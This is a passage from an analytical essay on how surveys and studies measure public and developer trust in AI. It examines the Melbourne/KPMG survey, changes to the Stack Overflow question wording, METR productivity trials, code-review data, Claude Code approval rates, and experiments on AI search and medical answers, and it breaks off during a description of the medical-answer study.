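Gillespie and colleagues argue that trust matters because it underpins acceptance and sustained adoption. They support this with two correlations, one of 0.70 between trust and acceptance and one of 0.48 between trust and use. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes together with variation in the other:

- trust and acceptance: 0.70² = 0.49, or 49 percent
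- trust and use: 0.48² ≈ 0.23, or 23 percent

Trust and acceptance overlap considerably, as expected when the same person reports both attitudes in one sitting. The link with use is much weaker. The remaining 77 percent of the variation in use is associated with other factors, such as having a job that requires AI. For example, only 37 percent of people who neither work nor study use AI for personal purposes at least every few months, compared with 59 percent of all respondents.

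Some of the correlation probably reflects where people live. In emerging economies, 57 percent of respondents trust AI and 80 percent use it at least every few months, while in advanced economies the figures are 39 and 58 percent. Pooling these groups produces a correlation even if trust makes little difference to use within each country. Individual countries can also break the pattern. More people use AI in Lithuania than in Hungary (69 percent versus 50 percent), but Lithuania's average trust score is lower (3.7 versus 4.1 out of 7).

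As in the fact-checking experiment, the correlation also does not show whether trust leads to use or use leads to trust.

### A model made entirely of opinions

Gillespie and colleagues then ask why some people trust AI more than others. They use a structural equation model, a statistical method that estimates several relationships at once and treats each concept as a hidden quantity behind several survey answers. The model has four "drivers" of trust:

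| Driver | What respondents reported | Link with trust | Direct link with acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions | Current laws make AI use safe; confidence that governments, companies, universities and hospitals will use AI in the public interest | 0.62 | 0.17 |
| Benefits | How far they expect AI to bring benefits | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Knowledge | Their understanding of AI, skill in using it and training | 0.11 | 0.12 |
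| Risks | How far AI's risks concern them | −0.08 | −0.05 |

The numbers are standardised so that they can be compared. A person whose confidence in institutions is one standard deviation above average should have a trust score about 0.62 standard deviations above average, if the other drivers are equal. The link between trust and acceptance is 0.43. The model's predictors explain 79 percent of the variation in trust, which is very high for survey research.

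None of these variables measures how well any AI system performs. Nearly all are people's reports about themselves or their opinions of AI and of institutions. The researchers could check only the answers about whether social media, virtual assistants and facial recognition use AI. A system's performance may influence trust indirectly, since people who have seen AI do good work will probably expect more benefits from it. But if medical or hiring systems became less accurate and nobody noticed, every number in the model would stay the same.

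The institutional link may also be strong partly because the questions overlap, as they do in the questionnaires that mix beliefs and intentions. The researchers report trust and perceived trustworthiness separately elsewhere, but in the model they merge them into one variable. That variable therefore includes the belief that AI is safe to use, while the institutional driver includes the belief that current laws make AI use safe. Someone who thinks AI is safe will tend to agree with both.

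Confidence in institutions can still be a good reason to trust a technology. Hardly anyone who takes a prescription drug has read the trial data. Most people rely on a regulator that has, and their trust is well placed if the regulator does its job. But most respondents did not know of any law or policy that applied to AI, and only 43 percent thought existing rules were adequate. Many of those who expressed confidence must have been relying on a general impression of their government or of technology companies.

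The advice based on the model has the same limitation. In the survey, 83 percent of people said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if safeguards such as human oversight or accuracy monitoring were in place. Gillespie and colleagues recommend that organisations invest in safeguards that "support and signal trustworthy use". Monitoring that finds errors and leads to repairs makes a system better, while a certificate that nobody acts on only signals trustworthy use, but either could raise the trust score.

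The researchers warn that their data come from a single point in time and can't establish causes, although they use causal words such as "driver" and "influence". People who like AI for unrelated reasons may see less need for stricter laws.

### Trust fell while use rose

The 2025 report is the fourth in a series that began in Australia in 2020. The third survey took place in 17 countries in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, and the researchers compared its results with those from the same countries two years later:

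| Average across 17 countries | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to rely on AI systems | 52% | 43% |
| See AI systems as trustworthy | 63% | 56% |
| Feel worried about AI systems | 49% | 62% |
| Employees who use AI at work | 54% | 67% |
| Employees who say their organisation uses AI | 34% | 71% |

This comparison is the survey's clearest evidence that adoption cannot be used to measure trust. AI use grew while public confidence fell, so treating use as a measure of confidence would have shown a large increase instead of a decline.

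The trends in trust and use, however, cover somewhat different things. The researchers asked about trust in generative AI only in 2024, so the trust comparison covers AI in general, healthcare and human resources, while chatbots probably account for much of the growth in use. Trust in chatbots may have changed differently. The question about use also changed, from whether an employee's organisation used AI (yes, no or don't know) in 2022 to how much it did in 2024. An employee who would have answered "don't know" in 2022 could choose "to a small extent" in 2024 and count as a yes. Some of the jump from 34 to 71 percent may come from this change, but use almost certainly rose, given that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months.

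Gillespie and colleagues think trust fell because people gained experience with AI. They suggest that employees went through "a healthy recalibration" of their trust as they ran into invented facts and other errors. This is plausible, but if it were the main cause, trust should have fallen most where use grew most. The country figures in the report's appendix don't show this pattern. In Japan, the share of people willing to rely on AI halved, from 43 to 21 percent, while employees' use barely changed, from 49 to 51 percent. In South Korea, use rose from 51 to 67 percent and the average willingness to rely stayed at 4.1. Across all 17 countries, the correlation between the growth in employees' use and the fall in average willingness to rely is almost exactly zero. These figures don't support the explanation, but they can't rule it out either, because there are so few countries and the averages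 are so rounded.

The survey does not measure what the systems can do, so it cannot show whether the change was healthy. Language models became much more capable between the two surveys, so some people may have grown more cautious about systems that were improving. Others may have trusted AI too much in 2022, in which case even a large fall in trust could be an improvement. Because opinion changed so quickly, the figures from the winter of 2024–25 may be a poor guide to opinion at the end of 2026.

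### Employees who do not check

Of the surveyed employees who use AI at work, 66 percent said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and 56 percent said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. Both figures include people who answered "rarely". The shares who answered "sometimes" or more often were 42 percent and 31 percent, respectively.

These answers suggest that people can be wary of AI and still rely on it. About half of employees (53 percent) said they were willing to trust AI for work, but a larger share of those who use it had accepted its output unchecked at least once. People under time pressure may skip checks they believe they should make, and about two in five said they sometimes or often couldn't complete their work without AI. In such cases, asking people whether they are willing to trust AI reveals little about what they do.

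The reported mistakes are the survey's closest evidence about how well AI works, but they do not give an error rate. A mistake can occur because a chatbot invented a figure or because an employee misread a correct one, and Gillespie and colleagues mention both possibilities. The survey also did not record how often respondents used AI without a problem or how many mistakes they made without AI. Asked about AI's overall effect in their workplace, 58 percent of employees said it had increased the quality or accuracy of work and decisions, while 10 percent said it had reduced it. All of these answers depend on people noticing errors, and someone who never checks AI output will notice fewer of them.

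### "Trust" in one study, "willingness to adopt" in another

A study of the metaphors Americans use for AI shows how much it matters what researchers call a set of questions. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked roughly 12,000 people between May 2023 and August 2024 to complete the sentence "AI is like…". Common answers compared AI to a tool, a brain or a search engine, and a few people called it a thief. Participants then answered two short questionnaires, one about trust and one about willingness to adopt AI.

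The items in these questionnaires closely resemble those in the Melbourne survey, but the names have moved:

| Item, in shortened form | Name in the Melbourne survey | Name in the metaphor study |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to rely on information from AI | Trust | Willingness to adopt |
| Willing to share information about oneself so that AI can perform a task | Trust | Willingness to adopt |
| AI produces accurate output | Perceived trustworthiness | Trust |
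| AI is safe and secure to use | Perceived trustworthiness | Trust |

The metaphor study's adoption scale has five items and the same seven answers, from "completely unwilling" to "completely willing". The resemblance suggests a common origin, but the published references don't establish one. Gillespie and colleagues adapted their trust scale from a measure Gillespie published in 2012. For their scale, Cheng and colleagues cite only Kelly, Kaye and Oviedo-Trespalacios's 2023 review of research on AI acceptance, and their reference list doesn't include Gillespie's work.

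The answers can reasonably be called either trust or willingness to adopt. They fit Mayer and co-authors' definition of trust, but a person who is willing to rely on AI, give it data and let it make decisions is also describing an intention to use it. A press office could therefore report the same answers as "fewer than half of people trust AI" or "fewer than half of people are willing to adopt AI". The first headline seems to be about the quality of the technology and the second about demand for it. If a researcher used the Melbourne trust scale to predict scores on the metaphor study's adoption scale, the problem of overlapping items would be extreme.

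Cheng and colleagues also used language models to score how warm and how competent each metaphor made AI appear. Apart from how much people used AI, warmth and competence were the strongest predictors of both trust and willingness to adopt it. People who described AI as a friend or an assistant tended to be more willing to rely on it, and the researchers warn that such trust may not be warranted in systems that produce false information. All the predictors together explained only 21 percent of the variation in trust and 18 percent of the variation in willingness to adopt, so the metaphors account for a small part of either. Warmth predicted these scores about as well as perceived competence did, even though warmth is not a measure of accuracy.

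### The case for asking about willingness

The Melbourne researchers can answer much of this criticism. They state their definition, publish the wording of their main questions and report perceived trustworthiness alongside trust. They also explain that trust is the lower of the two because relying on a system involves risk, while believing it is trustworthy does not. They never claim to have tested an AI system. In their conclusions, they say that high levels of trust and use "are not simply end goals" and recommend helping employees develop trust that fits what a system can do.

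Asking the public about willingness also has advantages over observing behaviour. Patients rarely choose whether their hospital uses AI to read a scan, and job applicants can hardly refuse to let an employer's software rank them, so their behaviour would look like complete reliance whatever they thought. A question about willingness lets them express a view, and it includes the third of respondents who seldom or never use AI on purpose. A government considering AI for public services needs to know whether people would object, and a survey is a sensible way to find out.

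Gillespie and colleagues treat the survey's results as a diagnosis, calling trust in AI "a significant challenge" because more than half of people are wary of it. Wariness is a problem for a company that wants customers, but whether it is a mistake depends on which system a person has in mind and how often that system is wrong. The survey's findings about employees who don't check AI output suggest that some of them trust AI too much. The link between trust and wider use also appeals to lawmakers, including those behind the European Union's AI Act.

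KPMG's involvement raises the question of whether a commercial interest shaped the results. The firm supported the work through a research partnership with the university and provided further funding, and the university also contributed. At least three of the 18 members of the advisory group work for KPMG, including its global head of AI. Gillespie and colleagues state that the university team conducted and reported the research independently, and the results give some support to this. Of the eight safeguards in the survey, assurance by an independent third party is the closest to an accounting firm's own business, and it came last. 74 percent of respondents said it would make them more willing to trust AI, compared with 82 to 86 percent for the other safeguards. Nothing in the published figures suggests that funding altered them. A sponsor could more easily influence the choice of questions,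 and this survey treats trust as something that organisations can build through governance, a service that consulting firms sell.

### Comparing countries

The survey's national rankings are among its most quoted results. Nigeria comes first, with 79 percent willing to trust AI, and Finland comes last, with 25 percent. The researchers had professional translators translate the questions into each language and other translators translate them back into English, to make sure the meaning was preserved. They also checked that differences between countries remained after adjusting for age and education.

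Even when a survey is well translated, the same score can mean different things in different countries. Statisticians check for this by testing measurement invariance, which is whether the items relate to the underlying attitude in the same way in each group. Suppose people in one country tend to choose the middle of any scale, so that one respondent in ten marks "neither" where someone with the same view elsewhere would mark "somewhat willing". On a single question, that country would appear ten percentage points less trusting even though attitudes were the same. The report describes tests of whether each scale is reliable, but no test of invariance across countries.

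A tendency to agree with whatever a survey asks does not explain the high trust scores in emerging economies well, because people there would then also have reported more worry. Instead, 56 percent of them felt worried about AI, compared with 64 percent in advanced economies. This makes it more likely that at least part of the difference in trust is real.

A greater concern is that online panels in emerging economies reach people who are more educated and more urban than the general population. In this survey, 87 percent of the Indian sample and 78 percent of the Nigerian sample have a university degree. Graduates in the survey trust AI more than non-graduates do, so the published percentages probably overstate trust in these countries. Adjusting for education helps when comparing graduates with graduates, but the data still lack the views of people who are not on the internet.

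Even perfectly comparable scores would not show where AI works best. Respondents in Lagos and Helsinki encounter different products in different languages, and the survey did not measure how well those products worked. A country's low score may reflect worse systems, more critical citizens or less confidence in the government.

### How press releases reworded the result

The University of Melbourne wrote in its press release, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, that more than half of people globally are "unwilling to trust AI". In the report, however, 35 percent are unwilling and 19 percent are neither willing nor unwilling. The release therefore counts undecided respondents as unwilling, although a few paragraphs later it correctly gives the share willing to trust AI as 46 percent.

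*Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*, an article in the Rwandan newspaper The New Times, lists among the key findings that many people are relying on AI output without evaluating its accuracy (66 percent) and "making mistakes in their work due to AI (56%)". The figures describe employees who use AI and include those who rarely do these things, but the present tense suggests a continuing habit among the general population.

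Other organisations interpreted the figures. *Global Study*, a release from Jersey Finance, which promotes the island's finance industry, states that the 46 percent "correlates with low levels of AI literacy". A single percentage can't correlate with anything. People who know more about AI do tend to trust it more, but in the researchers' model trust was linked much more weakly to knowledge than to confidence in institutions. *Australia lags in trust despite AI growing use*, an article in the trade magazine HCAMag, reports that 50 percent of Australians use AI regularly and only 36 percent are willing to trust it. The word "lags" implies that Australians should trust AI more, but that is true only if the systems available to them deserve more trust than they get, and the survey did not examine those systems.

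## The Stack Overflow survey: how a new question changed the trust figure

Many people in the Melbourne survey gave opinions of systems they had never used. Software developers can judge AI better, since most of them use it to write code and can run the code to see whether it works. Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, surveys developers every year and has asked about AI since 2023. It replaced its question about trust between the 2025 and 2026 surveys, so the sharp rise in its results may not mean that developers changed their minds. In 2025, about a third of developers trusted the accuracy of AI output, and in 2026 more than 87 percent had "some level of trust" in it.

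### The old question and the new one

*Creating benchmarkable components to measure the quality of AI-enhanced developer tools* (2025), a paper that assesses survey questions for developers, reprints Stack Overflow's earlier question, which asked how much respondents trust "the accuracy of the output from AI tools" as part of their development workflow. The possible answers were "highly trust", "somewhat trust", a neutral option, "somewhat distrust" and "highly distrust". Waters reports in *Developers Lean on AI More, But Report Growing Doubts About Accuracy* that 33 percent of respondents in 2025 trusted the output, including 3 percent who trusted it highly, and 46 percent distrusted it, leaving about 21 percent who did neither.

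Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) asked developers how much they trust "the output from AI tools or AI agents as part of your workflow". An agent is a program that carries out a series of steps by itself, such as editing several files and running tests. The table lists all the answers, from least to most guarded. The running total in each row is the percentage who "trust AI" if that answer and all those above it count as trust.

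| Answer in 2026 | Share | Running total | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions" | 6.6% | 7% | 949 |
| "I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions" | 16.3% | 23% | 2,329 |
| "I trust it for low-risk work tasks only" | 16.3% | 39% | 2,326 |
| "I trust it when I can easily verify the output" | 48.0% | 87% | 6,872 |
| "I do not trust it for most work tasks" | 12.3% | – | 1,754 |
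| "Not sure / I do not use AI tools" | 0.5% | – | 74 |

The new wording no longer mentions accuracy, so a developer who finds AI code useful as a rough draft can now express trust without believing the code is correct. The answer options changed even more. Four of them begin with "I trust it", and none is neutral. The only negative option is about "most" tasks, so nobody can report complete distrust, and some of the people who chose it may trust AI for a few tasks.

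A developer who uses AI daily, finds mistakes in its code daily and therefore tests everything might well have chosen "somewhat distrust" in 2025. In 2026 the same developer would probably choose "I trust it when I can easily verify the output". That would move the developer from the 46 percent to the 87 percent with no change in opinion or habits.

The running totals give four possible figures for how many developers trust AI. Two of them, 87 and 39 percent, are higher than the 2025 figure of 33 percent, and the other two are lower. Someone who counts developers as trusting AI only if they trust it for many tasks could report from the same table that trust had fallen to 23 percent. Stack Overflow does add that the trust is conditional, but it describes the 48 percent as trusting AI only for "low risk, easily verifiable tasks", which combines two separate answers. A total of 64 percent chose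 one of those two answers.

### Three figures for 2025

Stack Overflow compares the 87 percent with "31% last year", although other accounts of the 2025 survey give 33 or 29 percent. The 33 percent is the easiest to explain because it combines the "highly trust" and "somewhat trust" responses. LeadDev's *Trust in AI coding tools is plummeting* (2025) also gives this figure, and reports an equivalent of 43 percent for 2024.

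Stack Overflow's company blog post *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports that trust fell to 29 percent from 40 percent "in previous years". The 29 percent figure probably leaves out the 3 percent who trust AI highly. Subtracting them from the 33 percent gives about 30, and rounding could explain the remaining difference. Subtracting a similar share from the 43 percent of 2024 gives 40.

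No such explanation fits the 31 percent. Stack Overflow's press release for the earlier survey, *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025), gives 31 percent as the share of developers who *distrusted* AI's accuracy in 2024. Somebody may have copied the wrong number, or the company may have recalculated the 2025 figure for a different group of respondents. An error here would make little difference to a rise of more than 50 points.

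Digital Watch's *Survey finds developers value AI for ideas, not final answers* gives a fourth figure, reporting that only 3.1 percent of developers trust AI responses. That figure includes only those who answered "highly trust."

### Is output trusted if people check it first?

Nearly half of the respondents in 2026 chose the answer about verification, so the headline depends mainly on whether that answer counts as trust. Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable. A developer who tests every line before using it accepts little risk from the AI's mistakes, and is trusting the tests rather than the AI.

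There are two reasons to count the answer anyway. First, checks on software are rarely complete. A program can pass all its tests and still contain a security hole, so a developer who accepts it is exposed to whatever the tests missed. Second, the answer is ambiguous. Some respondents may mean that they trust output once they have checked it, and others that they trust AI with the kinds of task where checking would be easy, whether or not they check. The second group is vulnerable in the sense that Mayer and colleagues had in mind.

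Either way, the answer reveals more about the cost of checking than about the quality of the code. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand. An AI tool produces a draft in 5 minutes, the draft is wrong half the time, and the developer always spots a wrong draft and then does the task by hand. If checking takes 5 minutes, the average time is

5 + 5 + 0.5 × 60 = 40 minutes,

so using a tool that fails half the time saves 20 minutes. If checking takes half an hour, the average rises to 65 minutes and the same tool wastes time. A sensible developer would use it in the first case and avoid it in the second, although it is equally unreliable in both.

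Developers seem to use AI more where they can verify its output. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67 percent use AI to generate code in areas they know well, while only 20 percent use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot systems already serving customers. Mistakes in familiar code are easier to spot and fix. The "trust when I can verify" group may therefore be the best calibrated, even though its answer reflects poorly on the tools.

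### Wording, tools and sample

Three things changed between the surveys: the question, the tools and the people who answered. Each could have raised the figure.

The tools improved, and developers changed how they use them. Stack Overflow's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026) reports that 31 percent of respondents used AI agents in 2025, compared with 59 percent in a smaller survey in April 2026. Some developers probably trust AI more than they used to.

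The sample also shrank, from about 49,000 responses to 30,903, and fewer than half of the 2026 respondents answered the trust question. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that respondents choose to take part and hear about the survey mainly through Stack Overflow's own website, blog and emails. Regular visitors are therefore more likely to answer. Only 74 people chose the option for those who are unsure or don't use AI, whereas 16 percent of respondents in 2025 neither used AI tools nor planned to. Most non-users apparently skipped the 2026 question or never saw it, which would push the trust figure up.

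A different mix of countries could also have raised the figure, but not nearly enough to reach 87 percent. Among the ten countries with the most respondents in 2025, trust ranged from 22 percent in Germany to 56 percent in India. If Indian developers had replaced German ones in a tenth of the sample, the overall figure would have risen by 0.1 × (56 − 22), or 3.4 points. Even a survey of Indian developers alone would have found only 56 percent.

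The best evidence that the wording caused most of the change in the trust figure comes from another question in the same survey, about whether developers view the use of AI tools favourably. Its answers still range from very favourable to very unfavourable, and slightly more people answered it than answered the trust question.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| View AI tools favourably | 72% | 60% | 62% |
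| Trust AI output | 43% | 33% | 87% (new question) |

Favourable views of AI and trust in it fell by similar amounts from 2024 to 2025. From 2025 to 2026, trust rose by 54 points and favourable views by only 2. If better tools or a friendlier sample had caused such a large rise in trust, favourable views should have risen by much more than 2 points, even though liking a tool is not the same as trusting it.

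In 2025, 54 percent of respondents either trusted AI's accuracy or were neutral. For the new wording alone to raise the trust figure to 87 percent, all of those people and about seven in ten of those who distrusted AI would have had to choose one of the "I trust it" answers. That is a lot, but most distrustful developers could honestly say that they trust code they can easily verify.

Another survey suggests how much the middle option alone can affect the trust figure. Solidity (2026), the project behind a programming language for blockchain applications, reported that 55 percent of its developers trust AI output and 45 percent distrust it, with no neutral answers. Its distrust figure is almost the same as in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, but its trust figure is 22 points higher, which is about the size of Stack Overflow's neutral group. The two groups of developers differ, so this could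 be a coincidence.

Stack Overflow could have settled the matter with a split-sample test, in which a survey assigns the old question to half of the respondents at random and the new one to the other half. Both halves would have used the same tools and come from the same sample, so any difference beyond chance would be due to the question. Suppose the old question had produced 36 percent in 2026. The rise of 54 points would then divide into

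- 87 − 36 = 51 points from the new question
- 36 − 33 = 3 points from everything else.

With about 7,150 people in each half, the margin of error on each percentage would be little more than one point. The test would not separate the effect of better tools from the effect of a different sample. To do that, Stack Overflow would need to ask the same people in both years. The test also would not show whether AI code had become more accurate.

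### What the figure is used for

The survey's results for 2023 to 2025 show again that use and trust can move in opposite directions. The share of developers using AI tools rose from 44 percent in 2023 to 62 percent in 2024 and 79 percent in 2025, while trust in the tools' accuracy fell by 10 points between 2024 and 2025. The more widely quoted 84 percent for 2025 includes 5 percent who only planned to use the tools and 14 percent who used them monthly or less often.

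In McKinsey's interview *Building trust to scale AI*, Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, says that adoption has outpaced confidence and that the gap "is shaping how quickly AI can scale". The survey gives little support for the idea that low trust slows adoption, since adoption grew by 17 points in the year that trust fell. Low trust might still hold back riskier uses, but the question about accuracy did not cover those. Stack Overflow also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells AI companies access to its archive of answers as a way to improve trust.

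### Developers who felt faster and were slower

Developers who use AI on a task can't see how long it would have taken without AI. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested how well they estimate this. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take. The researchers then randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Because the tasks were fixed in advance, nobody could look more productive by splitting the work into smaller pieces.

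The researchers found that tasks took 19 percent longer on average when developers could use AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 percent. For a task that takes an hour without AI, they thought they needed 48 minutes with it but actually needed about 71.

They judged time reasonably well in general, since their forecasts of how long individual tasks would take correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, with or without AI. But they misjudged what AI contributed. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and a task that feels easier may also seem shorter.

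The developers in this study knew their projects extremely well, the projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the tools date from early 2025. Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from the results. METR (2025) later said it considered people's poor estimates of their own speed-up a much more robust finding than the slowdown itself.

The warning proved justified. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers:

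| Group | Change in task time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Developers from the original study, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Newly recruited developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates point to a speed-up, although both intervals include zero. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because AI adoption had begun to interfere with the experiment. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and between 30 and 50 percent of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without it. The study therefore missed many of the people and tasks that benefit most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put people off.

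Refusing to work without AI looks like strong evidence of trust, and it may be a reasonable response to real savings. But the original participants were slower with AI, and they would also have been sincere if they had refused to work without it. As the tools spread, researchers have a harder time finding people who will work without them, so they lose the comparison they need to check whether users are right.

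Self-reports of productivity also depend on how the question is worded. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in the spring and warned that people can answer questions about speed and value differently, since they use AI to quickly do things they otherwise wouldn't have done at all. According to *METR’s latest AI survey says developers feel faster, but value is murkier* (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

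### Doubled output and fewer human reviewers

The largest measured gain comes from a software company whose technology chief told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before accepting, rose from 21.2 to 44.3 per active developer. The researchers compared each developer before and after they started using AI and allowed for changes that affected everyone. They attribute a gain of about 1.5 times to AI use, and the rest of the increase may or may not be due to AI.

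They also checked whether code quality had fallen. If AI had filled the program with bad code, developers should have had to revert (undo) more of the accepted changes, but the share of reverts fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is better evidence about the code than any trust score, because a revert normally means that something went wrong.

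A revert, however, requires somebody to notice the problem, and the company's developers were looking less closely.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The revert rate can stay the same even if more defects go uncaught. If 4 percent of changes are defective and developers catch and revert half of them, the revert rate is 2 percent. If 8 percent are defective and developers catch and revert only a quarter, it is still 2 percent. There is no evidence that this happened at the company, and the automated reviewers may have caught as many defects as people used to. But He and colleagues caution that the revert rate does not capture missed defects, outages or code that becomes hard to maintain, and they say they cannot rule out harm to quality.

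Approvals without comments can also come from a shortage of time rather than confidence in the code. The typical reviewer gave about twice as many as before, while reviews with comments stayed at about three a month. Pull requests had tripled, but the number of reviewers had grown by only half. If approvals were counted as trust, reviewers would seem to have become much more confident in the code, but they may simply have had too much of it to read.

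### Acceptance and automatic approval

Companies that make coding tools can record developers' behaviour without a survey. One common measure is the acceptance rate, the share of the AI's suggestions that developers keep. In METR's first trial it was below 44 percent, and most participants said they made major changes to AI code to clean it up. Developers may therefore accept an incorrect suggestion as a starting point and rewrite it soon after, or reject a correct one because its style is wrong.

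For agents, the equivalent is whether people let the program act without asking. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, used to ask the user to approve each action by default, but users could switch to automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users did so in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 percent. The agent's longest stretches of uninterrupted work also grew, from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, although the median stretch stayed at about 45 seconds.

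Anthropic suggests that the gradual change reflects "a steady accumulation of trust", but adds that some users may just be adjusting the settings to their taste as they get to know the product. Digital Watch used the first explanation in its headline, *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. People who had bad experiences may also have stopped using the agent long before their 750th session, which would leave mostly satisfied users in the experienced group.

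In the same study, experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. They had probably changed how they supervise. Someone who approves every step has little need to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to step in when it goes wrong. If automatic approval measured trust and interruption measured distrust, these users would have become both more trusting and less trusting.

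Manual approval is no clearer a sign of trust. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users approve 97 percent of the agent's requests for permission, and takes this as a sign that reviewing can become a habit. Most requests are probably harmless, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them. If one request in a thousand would do damage, a user who catches every such request and one who catches none could both approve 97 percent of requests. To tell these users apart, someone has to examine what they approved, as with the two assistants whose answers users accepted equally often.

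As the title of that announcement indicates, Anthropic has made the more autonomous mode the default on several plans. The share of work that proceeds without manual approval will therefore rise even if no user changes their opinion of the agent. A new default can change a behavioural measure, just as a new set of answers changed Stack Overflow's trust figure.

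## Search, health and news answers: trust compared with measured accuracy

A developer who doubts AI-written code can run it, but someone who asks a search engine how often adults need vaccines, or asks a chatbot whether a baby's cough is serious, usually can't test the answer. Several researchers have measured people's trust in such answers and also checked whether the answers or their sources were sound.

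### Reference links in AI search

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, studied the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. In the spring of 2024, 4,927 US adults each read answers to nine queries, including whether more gun control would lead to more or less crime. The sample broadly matched the US population in age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers had collected the answers from Google that January and varied only how they presented them, so differences in the answers could not explain differences in trust between groups.

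Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that each answer was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy. Li and Aral reversed the rating for bias and averaged the five. They call this average trust, but all five items are beliefs about the answer, so it measures perceived trustworthiness. Participants separately rated how willing they were to share the answer with an interested friend. The five ratings were consistent with each other, with a Cronbach's alpha above 0.87 for every query, and Li and Aral cite a factor analysis as evidence of construct validity. Neither result shows whether the ratings depend on the answer being correct.

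| Change in presentation | Effect on trust | Effect on willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Add reference links | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| Make one of the links invalid | −0.02 (could be chance) | −0.01 (could be chance) |
| Highlight claims by how well web sources support them | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| Say that few users, rather than many, found the answer helpful | −0.21 | −0.29 |
| Explain how AI search works | −0.01 (could be chance) | +0.01 (could be chance) |

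Links made people trust the answers slightly more, and an invalid link (one that was broken or led to an irrelevant page) did not noticeably reduce that trust. People who saw links spent about six seconds longer on each query, but they spent no more time when a link was invalid.

Li and Aral did not grade all nine answers, but they noticed errors in two of them. One should have listed government policies to fight inflation. Instead, it included higher spending and tax cuts, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation." Adding the links significantly increased trust in this answer too, although readers could have spotted the mistake from the article's title.

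These effects are small. A rise of 0.09 on a seven-point scale is less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The evidence is also weaker than the main analysis suggests, because that analysis treats nine ratings from one person as if they came from nine people. When the researchers randomly reshuffled the groups 500 times as a check, an effect on trust as large as that of the links appeared in 3 percent of the reshuffles. The paper also reports that people trust AI search less than traditional search, but the difference was only 0.04 points and may be due to chance, since one at least as large appeared in 27 percent of the reshuffles.

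The result for invalid links has a further limit. Li and Aral changed only one link in an answer and left the others intact, so they did not test an answer whose references were all fake. A few participants may also have noticed the bad link. Suppose one reader in ten opens it, and half of those readers lower their rating by a full point. The average would then fall by

0.1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.05 points,

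which is about the largest drop that the data allow. The experiment shows that very few people reacted to the bad link, but it does not show that nobody did.

One group of participants read that a certain percentage of users had found AI answers on the topic helpful. The researchers drew that percentage at random, from 65 to 95 for some answers and from 5 to 35 for others, so it was not evidence of how helpful the answers were. Showing a low percentage instead of a high one reduced trust by more than twice as much as adding links increased it.

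The highlighting, by contrast, carried real information, with orange marking claims that other web pages contradicted and green marking claims with valid references. Highlighting lowered trust, most of all when participants saw only the orange marks. Li and Aral conclude that showing an AI's confidence makes people less trusting "whether that confidence is high or low". But no group saw only green marks, so the study did not test high confidence alone. Readers who learn that other sources dispute some of an answer's claims also have good reason to trust it less. A company that wanted the highest trust score would therefore remove the highlighting and keep the links.

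The paper also reports that trust predicts behaviour. For each extra point of trust, participants clicked 0.1 times more on the page and left it about one second sooner, but trust explained only about 0.1 percent of the variation in either measure. Many of the clicks were probably not on search results, because the page also included the six rating questions.

### Medical answers that physicians doubted

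*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), later published in NEJM AI, compared trust with accuracy more directly. The researchers took 150 patient questions and doctors' replies from the telemedicine site HealthTap, and generated another reply to each question with GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Four physicians judged whether each AI reply was accurate, answering yes, maybe or no. Based on their answers, 56 percent of the AI replies had high accuracy and 44 percent had low accuracy.

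In the first experiment, 98 people without medical expertise tried to tell whether a doctor or an AI had written each reply. They were right between 50 and 53 percent of the time, no better than chance. Their confidence averaged about 3.9 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

In the second experiment, 96 people each rated ten replies without knowing who had written them. All ratings except validity run from 1 to 5.

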